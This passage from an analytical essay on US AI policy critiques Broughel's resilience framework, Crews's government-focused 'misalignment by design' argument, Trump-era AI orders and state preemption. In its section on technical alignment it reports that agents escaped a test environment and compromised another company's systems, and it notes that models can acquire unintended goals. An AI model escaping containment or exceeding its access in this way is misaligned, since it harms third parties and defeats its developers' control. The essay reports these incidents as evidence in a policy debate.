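He also replies that trying to prevent a disaster can cause one. In a June 2023 Forbes article, *How Regulating AI Could Empower Bad Actors*, he argued that companies such as Microsoft and Google have the expertise and reputations to develop AI responsibly. He warned that hindering them would leave AI development to unknown and possibly dangerous developers, some of whom may already be working in secret. *Rules for Robots* makes the same argument about pauses and bans, giving North Korea, terrorists and hackers as examples.

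If the ban in the example also adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster costing 1,000, its expected cost rises by 10, and it is worthwhile only when the original danger is above 4 percent. If it adds five points, the threshold is 12 percent. The argument can therefore justify rejecting a ban, but only with an estimate of the added danger, which Broughel does not give. It also applies less to rules that let responsible companies continue, such as a duty to test their models.

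Broughel's better reason for his default is what he calls a presumption of liberty. When prevention and resilience cost about the same, he would respect people's freedom to act. This argument does not depend on counting rows, though readers can disagree about how much liberty is worth.

### What happened after Kyoto?

Broughel ends his climate comparison by remarking that the United States never joined the Kyoto treaty but roughly met what would have been its target. For this he cites a blog post by Anthony Watts, a critic of mainstream climate science. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *U.S. Meets Kyoto Emissions Targets Without Trying*, which reported Watts's claim, carbon emissions from American energy use in 2012 were the lowest since 1994.

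The official figures contradict the claim. The target was a 7 percent cut from 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012, according to Climate Action Tracker (2016). The target covered several greenhouse gases, while Watts used energy emissions for a single year. When Secretary of State John Kerry made a similar claim in 2013, the Associated Press found that emissions were still about 9 percent above 1990, as Grist reported. The Environmental Protection Agency's 2014 inventory, which includes all the main gases, put 2012 emissions at 4.7 percent above 1990. The United States therefore missed the target by almost 12 percentage points even in 2012, when emissions were the lowest of the five years.

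Emissions did fall for several years without the treaty, largely because cheap natural gas replaced coal in many power plants. That partly supports Broughel's faith in markets. But a weak economy also helped, as did a mild winter and lower demand for transport fuel in 2012, according to PJ Media (2013).

Later climate evidence is a stronger objection to the analogy. The Center of the American Experiment's *Footing the Bill* quotes Smith as writing that warming might or might not be a threat, but that policies against it posed "very real threats to our civilization". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, had already reported a discernible human influence on the climate in 1995, and in 2021 it called human-caused warming unequivocal. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so later cuts cannot fully make up for the delay.

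Smith's political question has held up better. World emissions rose from 38 billion tonnes in 1990 to 49 billion in 2010, according to IPCC figures in Scientific American's *Rich nations greenhouse gas emissions fall in 2012 led by US*. Emerging economies such as China and India drove the rise. The treaty did not limit their emissions, and American membership would not have changed that. This history is a reason to ask whether an AI policy can work, but it is a poor argument for waiting until the science is settled.

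### Licenses, pauses and pathogens

Broughel rejects the precautionary principle ("better safe than sorry") as a general guide. He calls it incoherent because forbidding a technology has risks too. His example is golden rice, which scientists engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, regulation delayed it by as much as ten years. Nuclear power may be a better example. *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the argument that overregulating nuclear energy led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution.

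He is especially skeptical of licenses for AI developers. He expects them to protect large companies from small competitors and open-source projects, as occupational licenses often protect people already in a trade. Before accepting a licensing system, he wants to see a clear path to success, flexibility for small firms and an easy way to repeal it, such as an expiration date. He also suggests that the main aim of proposals for drug-style approval may be to stifle open-source competition. He gives little evidence for this motive, although his paper asks everyone else for evidence.

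Occupational licensing is not the closest comparison for AI, because a bad hairdresser cannot hurt millions of people. Posner takes the opposite view to Broughel in *It's Time to Regulate Frontier AI the Way We Regulate Drugs*, starting from Anthropic's model Mythos, which can find and exploit hidden flaws in the software of banks and power grids. Anthropic delayed the model's public release and gave more than 40 organizations early access. Broughel could cite such early access, as Melugin did when she answered Hawley, to argue that companies behave responsibly without a license. That would be a weaker answer to Posner if the next company with such a model were less careful.

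The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, proposed in an open letter a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. Broughel answers that the proposal assumed, with little evidence, that more computing power meant more risk. He also doubts that all the signers were serious, since Elon Musk signed the letter and then launched an AI company. Musk's behavior doesn't affect whether a pause is wise, and someone who fears a race may still join it if nobody else stops.

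Some people want an international AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programs. Broughel points to that agency's mixed record with Iran and North Korea. By his own method, however, he should compare that record with a world that has no such agency, and he does not.

Broughel is also skeptical of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under official supervision, often with some rules relaxed. He thinks sandboxes can relieve an overregulated industry, but that they would add costs and limit consumers' choices where there are few rules to begin with.

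Broughel concedes that officials can sometimes be justified in acting before a harm occurs. He writes that the strictest oversight can make sense when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. For example, if certain AI software would probably give people easy access to methods for making dangerous pathogens, he considers it reasonable to restrict access to that software.

### The premises in 2026

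In 2023 Broughel thought it an open question whether AGI was achievable and described it as "still some way off". People still disagree about what would count as AGI. But AI models now solve famous open problems in mathematics and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. This makes one of the four scenarios that favor resilience, the one in which AGI is impossible, much less plausible.

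Broughel also assumed that early signs of trouble would come before an AI catastrophe. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, badly designed tests at AI companies led to cyberattacks on other organizations. Such signs support his prediction, but they only help if somebody acts on them in time. An official who follows his steps must still show that the problem is systemic and find its cause, and by then the companies may have moved on to more capable models.

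The evidence on biological risk bears directly on his concession. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. This is the kind of evidence Broughel asks for, and it suggests that those models did not give beginners easy access to dangerous methods. However, the trial cannot rule out a modest effect, and it did not test how much AI helps people with laboratory training.

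Models have also improved since then. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold covers known weapons, and the higher one covers novel weapons. A company's decision to take precautions is weaker evidence than a trial, but this decision concerns a much newer model.

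Whether Broughel's condition now holds depends on what he means by "likely", which he does not define. If he means more likely than not, the public evidence does not show that the condition is met. But a pathogen could kill so many people that restricting access might be worthwhile at a far lower probability, just as prevention was at 2 percent in the example. Restricting dangerous biological answers also does much less harm than banning AI, since most users would never notice the restrictions.

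### Later writing and CEI's advice to Congress

Broughel does not appear to have withdrawn or revised the framework since 2023, but he later put more weight on deliberate misuse. His June 2024 Forbes article, *California's SB 1047 Won't Address Existential Risks From AI*, criticized a state bill that would have required developers of the most advanced models to assess them for hazardous capabilities, report safety incidents and be able to shut the models down. He thought the bill was aimed mainly at accidents, while terrorists and hostile states might be the bigger concern and would ignore the law anyway.

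This overlooks that such a law can work without terrorists obeying it, as long as the company whose model they want to use does. The bill did address misuse, since the hazardous capabilities it covered included help with biological and chemical weapons. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

In the same article, Broughel accepted precaution against "clear and imminent existential threats" and compared it to keeping enriched uranium away from the public. He did not think AI's threats were obviously imminent, but he expected the worst of them to require preemptive action by the military and law enforcement. He also suggested more AI safety research inside military and intelligence agencies. Preemptive action of this kind is also prevention, though regulators would not carry it out, and he did not apply his four steps to it.

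In January 2025, CEI used *Rules for Robots* in *Free to Prosper*, its agenda for the new Congress. The agenda's chapter *Artificial intelligence* names Broughel and Melugin as its experts and repeats the four steps almost unchanged. CEI urges Congress to reject licensing, a federal AI agency and sweeping legislation, and to consider preempting broad state laws. It also opposes an international agency, arguing that one would undermine American sovereignty, whereas Broughel had questioned whether one would work.

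CEI's advice to Congress is firmer than the paper it is based on. Broughel would consider a license if it had an expiration date and enough evidence supported it, but CEI told Congress to resist all mandatory approval. CEI also left out his pathogen example and wrote only that national security agencies will often be best equipped to deal with bad actors.

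## Why does Wayne Crews see government as the main danger from AI?

James Broughel wants officials to prove that a problem exists before they regulate AI, but Clyde Wayne Crews would rather put limits on the officials themselves. He thinks lawsuits, insurers and competitors restrain a private company that builds harmful AI, while little restrains a government that misuses it. He first applied this argument to welfare and subsidies, and in 2026 he used it to criticize both OpenAI and the Trump administration.

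### From basic income to a bill of rights

In June 2018 Crews wrote a Forbes column about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone that some technology executives favor as a response to automation. He still cites the column for his view that the country can adapt to AI without social upheaval.

By 2023 Crews was more worried about government's dealings with the industry. President Biden had just announced voluntary safety commitments by seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Crews argued in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Careful*, an excerpt from his July 2023 Forbes column, that such "blueprints" turn the industry into a cartel, and that the first job was "to discipline AI's would-be regulators".

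In May 2024 he posted a paper with a draft law to do that. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *This model AI legislation would regulate government instead of the private sector* summarizes the draft. The draft would ban federal funding of private AI projects, limit agencies' uses of AI, and protect privacy and civil liberties against official misuse. Crews thought government misuse was arguably more urgent than misuse by private companies because people can already sue companies.

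In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Model Legislation On Artificial Intelligence To Regulate Government, Not Big Tech* (2024), Crews showed how far government use of AI had spread by citing a count from the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. It found about 1,200 current and planned uses at 20 agencies, with only about 200 in operation. Some, such as analyzing border camera footage, fit his worry about surveillance, but others, such as choosing targets for planetary rovers, do not. The auditors left out the Defense Department, so their count doesn't cover military AI, which concerns him more.

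### OpenAI's plan and Crews's reply

OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* in April 2026. It expected superintelligence to bring economic disruption, misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and possibly a loss of control over AI systems. It argued that markets alone could not manage this, and that electricity, cars and aviation had also needed new safety systems as they spread. Its proposals included:

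- a public wealth fund, with money from business and government, to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth
- temporary support, such as cash assistance and wage insurance, that would start when measures of disruption passed a threshold and phase out as conditions improved
- new safety institutions, a global network of AI institutes, and clear rules for government's own use of AI
- a shift in taxation from labor toward corporate profits and capital gains

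There is a reasonable case for these ideas. If AI moves income from wages to profits, programs that depend on payroll taxes will lose revenue just as more people need them. A fund would help people who own no shares, and an automatic trigger would spare laid-off workers a long wait for Congress to act.

In *Welcome to the Machine*, Crews (2026) replied that growing wealth should let the welfare state shrink. He doubted that temporary support would ever end, although the extra federal unemployment benefits of the pandemic did expire in September 2021. He also mocked OpenAI's hopes for jobs in care work as a "pedicure-and-backrub economy".

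Crews's main charge was "misalignment by design", his name for the fusion of government power and private AI firms. In the *CEI Report*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's press release for the study, he said that when government is a company's partner, funder, regulator and customer all at once, the company has more to gain from pleasing officials than from pleasing consumers, so its AI comes to serve political priorities.

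Crews would therefore forbid federal subsidies for AI, federal direction of private deployment, and the use of AI in warrantless surveillance. He also wants agencies to use less AI and be less willing to cover contractors' legal losses. He welcomed OpenAI's call for rules on government use of AI, but thought the rest of OpenAI's plan would undo the benefits of those rules.

### Do his premises hold?

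Government clearly influences AI, but much of Crews's evidence comes from other industries. He cites a $42 billion federal broadband program and the Trump administration's stake in the chipmaker Intel. Neither shows how much AI developers depend on federal money, and the technology giants spend enormous sums of their own on AI.

Military use is better evidence of the danger from government. Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon over demands for unrestricted military and surveillance use of its models. Liccardo (2026) writes in *AI doesn’t need a regulator. It needs a referee* that the Pentagon then removed Anthropic's model from its computers while the National Security Agency installed it in classified networks. Crews thinks it matters more which demands other contractors have accepted.

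Crews is most persuasive on surveillance. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Misalignment by design*, a two-part post online by September 2026, he points out that AI makes it much cheaper to collect information, monitor people and predict their behavior. Governments have often left people alone partly because they lacked the staff to watch everyone. This worry doesn't depend on a view of free markets. But agencies also buy personal data from private brokers, so a ban on warrantless surveillance would have to cover those purchases.

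Crews's second premise is that partnerships favor dominant firms and outlast the administration that creates them. Large companies can spare more people for standards boards and White House meetings, but the evidence that partnerships last is mixed. Soon after taking office in 2025, Trump told officials to end Biden's measures on advanced AI (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). But an office with staff and a budget is harder to abolish than an executive order, and the AI Safety Institute founded under Biden survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A 2026 Senate draft would write the center into law.

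Dominant firms can also entrench themselves without government help. Thayer argues in *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* that doing nothing means accepting whatever market structure emerges, as happened with social media.

Crews also believes that contracts, insurance and competition contain risk better than officials do. An insurer can charge a careless developer more or refuse coverage until the developer fixes a problem. Insurance works well for frequent, moderate losses but badly for a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the owners can lose only the value of the company. Their expected loss is therefore $1 billion, a tenth of the expected damage, which gives them a financial reason to take too little care.

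Insurers face a similar problem, since one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. In late 2025 some American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies, while a few specialists began selling AI coverage. This early evidence mostly concerns ordinary commercial losses and does not settle whether anyone would insure a catastrophe. In *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk*, Hemphill and Longstreet also favor private governance, but they start from the view that no existing AI posed a real threat to humanity.

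Crews could answer that Washington weakens insurance by taking on risks itself. Nuclear power partly supports that argument, because Congress has limited reactor operators' liability since 1957. But Congress did so because private insurers would not cover the full risk.

One of his own examples also weakens his argument. He blames regulation that keeps industries separate for the 2021 Colonial Pipeline shutdown, in which a ransomware attack on a private company led to gasoline shortages in the eastern United States. But federal cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines were voluntary at the time, and officials introduced mandatory rules only after the attack.

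The biggest gap in Crews's argument is liability. In *Misalignment by design*, he concedes that the country has arguably been negligent in developing liability rules for harmful new technologies. Yet a few months earlier, he had listed "liability exposure" for AI developers among his objections to the Senate draft. He may prefer that courts develop liability case by case rather than have Congress write duties into law, but he does not say which rules are missing.

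### Can AI be misaligned without government?

Crews fairly defines alignment in its usual technical sense and then also applies the word to a political problem. This second use makes a good slogan, but keeping government out of AI would not solve the technical problem.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* explains that developers shape a model's training environment but don't directly program every internal behavior. A model can therefore acquire a goal that nobody chose, and this is equally true at a company with no subsidies or federal contracts. In August 2026 LawAI (2026) listed recent failures to contain AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute. In one, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These incidents show that private developers can lose control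 of what they build, though they don't prove that the agents had hidden goals.

Crews comes closest to answering this in *Misalignment by design*. He accepts that powerful technologies need liability and institutional discipline, but argues that "the dominant risk" is government using AI on a new scale. He doesn't estimate either danger. Even if government is the larger danger, the other may still need a remedy, and he doesn't explain how liability would reveal an AI system's unintended goal before it did serious harm.

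He is right that technical alignment isn't enough, because a surveillance system that obeys its operators perfectly is still dangerous if they abuse it. The two dangers can also combine, since an army could deploy a model that its developers do not fully control.

### CEI on Trump's AI policy

CEI's staff have welcomed the Trump administration's deregulatory language but criticized much of what came with it. In *CEI experts react to White House AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, Jessica Melugin called the plan "a mixed bag". She praised its resistance to state regulation but doubted that officials could distinguish bias from minority opinion. CEI economist Ryan Young warned that export subsidies would reward companies for courting agencies instead of improving their technology.

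Crews went further in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump's AI Action Plan*, objecting to new AI infrastructure on federal land and proposing a national pause on AI subsidies, central frameworks and federal deployment. The Electronic Privacy Information Center made the opposite complaint in *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), accusing the administration of ignoring the harms of an unregulated industry.

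On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. Crews responded four days later with a post titled "Trump's AI order: Preempting the States Without Unleashing Washington". The title sums up his position well, but the order did not fit it well. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025), the order let agencies consider making grants conditional on a state's AI laws and affected eligibility for broadband money. Crews uses the same $42 billion broadband program as an example of federal control, and in the second part of *Misalignment by design* he calls government funding a form of regulation.

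Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a 391-page draft bill on March 18, 2026, two days before the White House sent Congress a framework for AI legislation. Her draft would have the Federal Trade Commission oversee chatbot design, the Energy Department test advanced models, and public companies report AI-related layoffs every quarter. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump’s AI plan clears the field — then occupies it*, Crews objected that a later progressive administration could use these powers for its own ends. He also complained that the draft hardly mentioned the Defense Department.

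Crews was right that the administration wanted more than deregulation. *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, found that five of the framework's seven pillars called for new federal action.

Trump's order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary process for reviewing advanced AI models. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Crews praised the order for rejecting licenses. But he worried about the government choosing "trusted partners", and warned that voluntary cooperation could become "an unofficial system of AI governance".

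### The Anthropic order and the September accord

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export-control law because it restricted the mere use of a model.

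The department lifted the order in less than three weeks. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treats the reversal as part of a volatile policy. S&P Global (2026) reported that a senior Commerce official told Congress that other agencies had conducted no review and that none was required.

No CEI comment on the Anthropic order could be found, and Crews does not mention it in either part of *Misalignment by design*. The omission is surprising because the order is the best recent example of what he fears. The president had just rejected licensing, yet Anthropic now needed official permission to serve many of its customers. The review process was also secret. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked Trump to publish it.

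The episode does not support all of his argument. It hurt a leading AI company, but his theory predicts that federal involvement will favor such companies. The department also relied on existing export law, which Rozenshtein considered a plausible legal basis, so a ban on new AI regulation would probably not have stopped the department. A public law with clear criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal might have restrained officials better than having no AI law.

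The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is closer to the partnerships Crews describes. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes it as a voluntary framework for self-regulation that leading technology executives signed at the White House. No CEI comment on the accord could be found either.

Crews would have good reason to ask who benefits from the push for AI safety rules. Hallas (2026), in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*, reports that critics suspect the push is meant to sideline American companies that favor open models. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. But a company can want a rule for selfish reasons and still be right that the rule is needed. Self-regulation is also closer to Crews's preferred remedies than federal inspection would be. Who benefits depends largely on whether small developers will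 eventually have to meet standards designed for the largest companies.

### Should Washington override the states?

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) wants Congress to preempt state AI laws. In its October 2025 comments to the White House, which mostly concern antitrust, it called this "likely the single best thing Congress could do" for AI. CEI argues that AI is interstate commerce, which the Constitution puts under Congress's authority. It also argues that companies can't easily build a different model for every state, so the strictest large state may set the rules for everyone, which would hurt small companies most because they have fewer lawyers.

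Congress almost certainly has the power to preempt most of these laws. But Crews overstates the case when he writes that states lack the authority to impede interstate commerce. States may regulate products sold within their borders if they do not discriminate against other states or burden trade too heavily. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, although out-of-state farmers produced nearly all the pork sold there.

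CEI also cited about 1,000 AI-related bills "enacted or pending" in the states, a figure from the tracking service MultiState. That figure combines laws with proposals that may never pass. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted only about 100 measures that states adopted in 2025. RealClearMarkets' *Do Not Regulate Away Playing Field-Leveling AI* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 bills had been introduced by March 2026.

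Congress has been reluctant to act. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and another attempt failed that December. Trump's order followed, but the Brennan Center's *Trump’s AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) explains that a president cannot preempt state law by executive order. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September 2026. It is unclear whether any preemption bill has advanced since then.

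Supporters of state regulation argue that the states have acted while Congress has not. Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* credits the states with a decade of leadership on privacy, online safety and AI oversight. If Congress removed state laws without replacing them, consumers could lose protections. This view has support in both parties. VanDruff and Gorecki (2025), in *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws*, describe opposition from bipartisan coalitions of state attorneys general, and Jipping and Malcolm (2025), in *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, raise a conservative concern about federalism.

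Crews recognizes that preemption is in tension with his distrust of Washington. He calls it "only half the job" and wants Congress to bar the federal government from most AI regulation as well. Courts would still apply ordinary law on fraud, negligence and contracts. Many preemption proposals contain a similar exception for "generally applicable" laws, but LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* reports that experts disagree about what the phrase covers.

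His solution is consistent, but Congress is unlikely to adopt it. Members who are reluctant to override their own states will usually want federal protections in exchange, and the March framework offered that bargain. Crews also ends *Misalignment by design* by endorsing "competitive federalism", which normally means letting states try different rules and learn from the results. He could mean competition in taxes, energy and ordinary law, but he doesn't explain why AI rules should be an exception. A later Congress could also repeal his ban on federal regulation while leaving the states preempted.
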